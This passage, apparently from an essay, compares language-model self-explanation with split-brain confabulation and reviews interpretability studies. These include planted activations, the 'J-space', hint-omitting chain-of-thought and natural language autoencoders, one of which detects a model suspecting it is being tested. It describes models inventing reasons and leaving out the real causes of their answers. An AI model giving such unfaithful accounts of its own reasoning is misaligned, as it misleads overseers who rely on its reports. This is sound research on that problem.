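To find out which, Lindsey changed those earlier activations by injecting the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The text stayed the same, so a model that relied only on it should still have answered that the word was unintended. Instead, the models more often answered that they had intended it. Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

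As controls, he also injected a random word, to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the forced word, and asked the model to copy out the sentence, to test whether the injection had damaged its reading of the text. In the most informative control, he moved the injection later, to the experimenter's question about whether the model had meant to say the word. This did not produce a similar effect, as it should have if the injection had simply made the model favourable towards bread or more inclined to agree.

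The model's report therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared. In terms of the test for disconnection, the model's account changed when an internal state changed, even though the action and the visible context stayed the same.

Unlike in that test, though, the planted pattern did not cause the model to say "bread", because the experimenter wrote the word. The model was wrong when it said that it had meant to. This doesn't show that it reads its states badly, since a forged record would have fooled even a perfect reader. But the bread test shows only that models use such a record, not whether the record usually contains the real reasons for an answer.

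It is also unclear what the model was checking. Lindsey describes the planted pattern as something like an intention to say "bread", because he collected it when the model was about to talk about bread. But he injected it while the model was reading the sentence, so the model might have taken the sentence to be related to bread and judged the word a reasonable response. The copying control shows that the model could still read the exact words, but not what the model took them to be about. Lindsey allows for this by describing a range of possibilities, from working out the answer again from the original text to reading a stored intention.

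When the model accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" case, the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it. Lindsey still did not count that reply as disowning the word, which makes the effect look slightly larger.

The invented reasons are much like P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed. The model had a record of intending to output "bread" but no record of why, since there was no reason, so it made up one that fitted the sentence. A model can therefore use an earlier state to report *whether* it intended an output and still guess when it reports *why*.

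In the forced-word test, injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. It had no effect at the layer about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at noticing injected thoughts. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that models have several narrow abilities to read their own states rather than one general ability.

### The part of a model's activity it can put into words

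Models may be able to read some of their internal states and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the readable states directly, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or piece of a word the model can write, they estimated which pattern of activations would make the model more likely to write it, either immediately or later. They averaged these estimates over 1,000 texts, so that a pattern would count only if it generally led to the word.

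The J-space is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool used to calculate it. At any moment it contains about 25 active patterns, although many overlap in meaning. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The rest of the activity lacks the direct link to words that these patterns have.

The J-space is a small part of the model's internal state, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They repeated this with many concepts, splitting each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new answer among the model's five most likely responses on 59% of trials,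 compared with only 5% for the outside part, even though the outside part made up about 93% of the pattern's variance.

Reports of injected thoughts depended on the same patterns. The researchers had already written for the model that it had detected a thought, so this tested whether it could name the thought, not whether it could notice one. With no injection, the model's most likely guess was "elephant", and the pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model read the question. That might explain why models have favourite wrong answers, although Lederman and Mahowald looked for an early trace of "apple" in Qwen with a simpler method and did not find one.

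The J-space also takes part in some kinds of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

But some processing does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in Spanish, so the language it wrote in did not depend on the pattern it used to answer questions about the language.

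This is the most striking parallel to a split-brain patient in these experiments, because one process acts correctly on the information while the model's report about it follows a different, altered source. The report describes a passage, though, and doesn't explain why the model wrote in Spanish.

### Taking the reportable part away

Gurnee and colleagues then removed much of the J-space by repeatedly erasing its 10 most active patterns across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for the words the model was about to write, so that they wouldn't simply stop it from answering.

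The model could still write fluently, classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But it did much worse on tasks that require holding information internally, such as summarising, translating and answering questions like the one about the spider. With the strongest removal, its accuracy on those questions fell to almost zero. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, probably because the written steps made up for the missing patterns.

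Removing the J-space also changed how the model described its stream of consciousness. It normally used the language of feeling and experience, but without the J-space it described its processing in a flat, mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from somebody they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so the change is weak evidence about whether the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

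In another experiment, the J-space contained an objection that the model did not express. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options where neither was obviously correct, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after this, the word "BUT" became strongly active in the J-space. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. In 11% it stopped writing, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

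The model argued for the wrong answer in only 3% of cases when the researchers made it state a false fact, such as the wrong capital city, or misreport what somebody else would prefer.

Like the people in the swapped-photograph experiment, the model gave reasons for a choice it had not made. But most of those people probably noticed nothing wrong, whereas there was a sign of conflict inside the model. In the forced-word test, models usually disowned the word when asked whether they had meant it. Nobody asked here, so the model may have been able to report the conflict but not been prompted to. It may also have been arguing for the side it was given, as the writer of a debating speech does.

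### Two neuroscientists respond

Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. On this theory, specialised processes in the brain operate mostly outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where speech, reasoning and many other processes can use it.

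In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache find many similarities between the model's workspace and the human one. Both hold little at a time, have contents that can be reported, and matter most for deliberate thinking. But the commentators point out that the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and has nothing quite like the loops of activity that sustain information in the brain. Their reading is informed but not detached, because they exchanged ideas with Lindsey while writing it, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments in the paper.

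They also connect the J-space to confabulation. They write that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking, and that in many other situations people develop a "fictitious interpretation" of their own minds. They cite Gazzaniga and the swapped photographs as evidence. They suspect that the J-space has the same limitation and give Claude's account of how it adds as an example, but they concede that this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

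In their experiments on report, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to name a sport, a language or an injected thought, not to explain how they reached an answer. Any link between the J-space and self-explanations is therefore an inference.

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21, 42 and 49 in order, so the model could report the result of each step. It may not be able to report the rough estimate and the last-digit lookup that produce a single sum. If so, it is reasonable to infer that a model asked how it got 49 could correctly report that it had passed through 21 and 42 but misdescribe how it did each step.

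A researcher could check part of this by replacing the 21 in the J-space with another number, keeping 49 as the written answer, and asking the model for its steps. If the model still gave 21, it would probably be working out the steps again from the problem. If it gave the replacement, its explanation would depend on an internal state that appears nowhere in the text.

Claude has no hemispheres, but Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether researchers could partition a model so that it had two J-spaces, which might sometimes disagree as the two halves of a split brain do.

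## Is a disconnected interpreter the right description of a language model explaining itself?

Dehaene and Naccache imagined a language model divided in two, but other researchers have compared undivided models with split-brain patients. Some mean it as a loose analogy and others as a diagnosis. The comparison involves two claims: that a model's explanations don't depend on what caused its answers, and that a distinct part of the model makes them up. The first claim could be true of a model even if the second isn't.

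### Who makes the comparison

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention Gazzaniga's interpreter in an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and call the resemblance a "speculative analogy". They focus mainly on the reasoning that models write before answering. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning relied on it as a true account of the model's processing.

Barez and colleagues compare language models to brains because both do many things at once and then describe them in sequence. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the answer, find it in the 8 times table and calculate it, all in parallel, and then write out a single method. Such an account can leave a lot out and still be connected to the process it describes. A cook who says that she tasted the soup and added salt has skipped most of what her brain did, but her account still depends on what happened.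 Barez and colleagues treat Claude's account of 36 + 59 as this kind of omission. That seems too generous, because the account also included a carried 1 that researchers did not find when they traced Claude's computation.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is similarly cautious, suggesting only that models' output "may exhibit a structural analog of confabulation".

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the brain runs several partial accounts of what it is doing, with no single official record, and that people's sense of being one self comes from the story they settle into. She uses Gazzaniga's patients as evidence that this story does not simply record what the brain did. When a hint in the prompt causes a model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint,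 she considers this structurally analogous to a right hemisphere that acts and a left hemisphere that explains. She also thinks that models' unreliable reports of injected thoughts, which mix real access with fluent invention, match Gazzaniga's interpreter.

Šekrst's paper also warns against trusting an explanation just because it is correct. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas internally before answering "Austin". If it then wrote that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its explanation would match its processing. But the match might exist only because the same training texts shaped both the answer and the explanation. Šekrst also claims that nothing in the model reads its processing to write the explanation, but she doesn't test this. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced an internal "soccer" with "rugby",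 the model's report changed too, so replacing Texas might well change the explanation.

Sarkar (2024) makes the firmest claim of disconnection, and he does so without relying on neurology. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, he argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", in which the model again predicts one word after another and never inspects how it produced the original output. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The lawyer had asked whether the output was true, not what had caused it, but he made the mistake that worries Sarkar, treating a second output as an inspection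 of the first.

### Running the same model again

Sarkar's argument is sound if information about the first run is not available to the second. But in most current models it is available, because each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Programs usually store these results to avoid recomputing them. If the stored results are lost, the model can recompute them from the same text, because the same weights and text produce almost exactly the same activations.

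P.S.'s left hemisphere could not rerun what his right hemisphere had done with the snow scene. The closest equivalent to his situation would be a different model that received only the transcript. It could read the question and the answer but would process them in its own way.

The connection inside a model has limits. If the model works something out in its last few layers just before answering, only those layers can read the result when it later writes the explanation, and they have little processing left to turn it into words. A cause could therefore shape an answer without reaching the explanation. This follows from the design, not from experiments, but it would explain why some internal states are easier to report than others.

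The forced-word test is good evidence that models sometimes use the connection. Planting a pattern in Claude's earlier activations made it more likely to claim a word it had not chosen, though the text stayed the same. Lindsey ran that test after Sarkar wrote his paper, and the result makes the "cannot" in Sarkar's title too strong. Sarkar may still be right about most of the explanations people ask for.

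A language model uses the same weights to answer and to explain, whereas Gazzaniga's interpreter has a location, and surgeons can cut it off from the rest of the brain. The model could still have a separate process for explaining, just as one chip can run both a calculator and a word processor. Claude, for example, seems to use one method to add and another to describe addition. But no part of a language model's design is reserved for explaining, so anyone who claims that a model has an interpreter needs to identify it.

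### When the cause is in the prompt

The comparison is weakest for hints in the prompt, which is where Šekrst applies it most directly. The models in the expert-hint study could still read the expert's sentence when they explained their answers, so a cut connection can't be the reason they left it out.

Training might explain a language model's accounts of itself better than a disconnected interpreter does. Šekrst points out that developers reward models for giving reasons that human evaluators like, and she compares the result to a press release issued after the decision. Barez and colleagues report a comparison by Chua and Evans that is consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints in its written reasoning 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Both models had the hints in their prompts, so the difference probably comes from what each had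 learned to write. The rate also varies with the test. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, R1 acknowledged only about 39% of planted answers. Both studies looked at reasoning written before the answer, but the same habits could easily carry over to explanations written afterwards.

Models also learn to explain from human text, which may be where Claude got its schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59. P.S. had to make up his explanation about the chicken shed on the spot, whereas a model is more like someone who learned to cook by smell but learned to talk about cooking from recipe books. She might sincerely describe a method she never uses, without needing an interpreter.

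If this is right, models' false explanations should resemble accounts of how people do a task, even when the model does it differently. The best place to look for real self-knowledge would then be where there is no human account to copy. For example, Plunkett and others trained models to use random weights, which the models could then report.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, instead model people as if each had a language model in the brain that continues whatever pattern they are in. They claim only that this description is useful, not that people really work this way. On this picture, the claw, the shovel and the experimenter's question act as a prompt, and the chicken shed is a likely continuation. P.S. and a language model would then resemble each other because both produce what usually comes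 next, which is a form of general inference that doesn't need a special system.

### Explaining the rule and breaking it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, uses the phrase "computational split-brain syndrome" for a different problem, in which a model can state a rule but doesn't follow it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and that subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 gives 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. Asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example, and concluded that 9.90 is larger.

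Zhang traces this to three causes that reinforce one another. First, a symbol carries associations from unrelated contexts. LLaMA2, an older model, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, Zhang argues that the parts of the network that have to produce the result can't do exact arithmetic, so they fall back on stored patterns that link problems to answers. Third, models learn instructions and worked results as separate patterns of text, and nothing in their training makes the instructions guide the results.

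In the chicken-shed case, P.S. chose correctly but gave a wrong reason. Zhang's models do almost the opposite, giving the right method and then getting the wrong result. They are also describing how to compare decimals in general, not how they reached a particular answer. Claude compared the two numbers correctly in its worked example, so it had the ability but failed to use it when asked directly.

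Zhang's work matters more for self-explanation if it shows that describing a procedure and carrying it out use separate routes inside a model, because a model might then describe one procedure while using another. But the evidence for separate routes comes partly from t-SNE, a technique that reduces complicated data to a two-dimensional picture, and Zhang acknowledges that it may miss relevant structure.

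### A second model that describes the first

Researchers can also avoid asking the model to explain itself and have another system describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to do this at Anthropic. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In theirs, the code is English. It works like this:

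1. The researchers record an activation from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. A specially trained copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives that activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of four or five short fragments.
3. Another trained copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

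Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also become more informative as reconstruction improves. The researchers score the result by comparing it with a system that always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of guessing the average)

If the average squared errors are 30 and 100, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

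Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose an activation is described as going with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If the second part were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A high score would therefore support the claim about the words but not the claim about the decision.

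One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests fits this objection. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims that were related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Claims that were nearly right apparently still helped the reconstruction. The test covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about its reasoning. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

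Editing a description can change what the model does, which supports the method. At the end of a line of verse, the verbalizer's description indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but argue that the evidence for the description came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They suggest routinely editing a claim to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score gives the claim no support. Otherwise, the researcher would steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

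Checking that a measure changes as expected when the prompt changes is sensible, but it can leave open what a state means. Anthropic's researchers used the descriptions to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested, and the measure changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic. A state that only registered that a prompt looked artificial would respond the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids the problem by calling descriptions plausible or implausible, because even a description that seems wrong for the text might be true of the underlying computation.

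Šekrst and Geld liken the verbalizer to P.S.'s speaking hemisphere and to the self-interpreting mind in Carruthers's theory, except that it isn't part of the system it interprets. In that respect, it fits Gazzaniga's idea better than an ordinary language model does. However, P.S.'s left hemisphere saw the cards and the moving hand but not the hidden cause, while the verbalizer receives the hidden state but not the question or the answer.

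The verbalizer is also measurably connected to the activation it describes. If its descriptions ignored the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, and the score would be at most zero. The verbalizer is less reliable about what a state is for, which makes it more like V.P., who reported her fear correctly but seems to have guessed at its cause.

### Four descriptions and what they predict

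A language model's explanation of its own answer could come from a disconnected interpreter, but at least three other descriptions are possible. The table compares their predictions. In the second column, a researcher changes an internal cause of the answer without changing the answer or the rest of the text. The "outsider" is an equally capable model that reads the same text.

| Description | What happens to the explanation when the internal cause changes? | How does the model compare with an outsider? | What should damage do? |
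|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected interpreter | Nothing | No more accurate | Some damage should ruin the model's explanations of its own answers and little else |
| General inference from visible evidence | Nothing | No more accurate | Damage to self-explanation should also harm explanations of others' answers |
| Detection signal with invented content | The model may notice a change, but its account of what changed, or why, is a guess | Better at telling whether something happened, no better at saying what | Noticing and describing should be separable |
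| Partly connected reporter | It follows some causes and not others | More accurate about the causes it can read | Cutting the connection should leave fluent but less accurate explanations |

In the expert-hint study, erasing the record of the expert's choice had no reliable effect on the explanations. This result fits both a disconnected interpreter and general inference. But the study tested small models, in which a connection between the record and the explanations might be weak or absent.

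Mayne and colleagues' results mostly support general inference, because explanations from another family of models were nearly as useful for predicting a model's behaviour as the model's own explanations. Its own were slightly more useful, so a partial connection is still possible.

The experiments on injected thoughts suggest that a model can detect an injected thought but make up its content. Qwen often noticed that something was there and then guessed "apple". The forced-word test fits this description too, because an earlier state influenced whether Claude said it had meant the word, but Claude made up its reason for choosing it.

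The best evidence for a partly connected reporter is that the content of some reports followed the model's internal state, as when the model said "rugby" after researchers replaced "soccer" in that state. The random weights are weaker evidence because they are lasting habits of the model. This evidence is indirect because none of these reports explained how the model reached an answer.

The idea of a partly connected reporter can also fit almost any mixture of successes and failures, so it is useful only if we can say in advance which causes a model can report. The J-space, the small set of patterns linked to words, offers a way to do that. A model should be able to report a cause that appears in the J-space, such as Texas, and should have to guess about one that doesn't. The rough estimate a model uses to add 36 and 59 may be a cause that doesn't appear there.

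The disconnected interpreter has the least support of the four descriptions. In large models, at least some reports depend on internal states. Where there is no sign of such a connection, general inference would produce the same explanations without a dedicated system.

### Damaging explaining and sparing answering

Changing a hidden cause can't show whether an explanation comes from a disconnected interpreter or from general inference, because the explanation should stay the same either way. Damage might distinguish the two. Neurologists have to wait for a patient with the right injury, but researchers can switch parts of a model off and back on.

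Researchers could start with a model like Plunkett's, trained to choose using random weights, so that the true explanation is known but can't be guessed. They would measure how well the model chooses, how accurately it reports its own weights, and how well it works out another model's weights from a list of that model's choices. Then they would switch off many small groups of components, one group at a time, and measure all three abilities again. They would need to confirm any effect on questions they hadn't used to find the groups that matter.

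If switching off one group ruined the model's reports of its own weights but left it able to choose and to work out the other model's weights, that would be the first real evidence of a dedicated explainer. If its accounts of itself and of the other model got worse together, general inference would be the better description.

The reverse case would be a group whose removal ruined the model's choices but left it able to report its old weights correctly. Finding both cases would give a double dissociation between explaining and answering. It would still not show that the explainer is specific to the model's own behaviour, which is why the test with the other model's choices matters.

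Researchers have to keep the damage in place both while the model chooses and while it explains. If they switched components off only during the explanation, the choice would be unaffected because the model had already made it. They should also report the results for every group of components they damaged, because Plaut's network produced opposite deficits without separate systems, and a few extreme cases can look like a double dissociation by chance.

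A subtler problem is that models often have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one route, another can take over. A damaged model might therefore keep giving the right answers by a new method while still describing the old one. Its explanation would then be wrong even if the damage hadn't affected its ability to explain. The researchers would have to re-estimate the weights behind the model's choices after the damage and compare its reports with the new estimates.

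In the closest existing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of Claude's J-space, which flattened its descriptions of both its own experience and another person's. This is slight evidence against a dedicated explanatory system, although the researchers were not testing Claude's explanations of its answers.

Researchers can also learn from what a system lacks by design, without damaging it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) does this for word production by comparing language models with patients who have lost some of their language. The outsider allows the same kind of test for self-explanation, because it never had access to the first model's activations. If it explains the first model's choices as accurately as the first model does, any connection the first model has to its own activations isn't improving its explanations.
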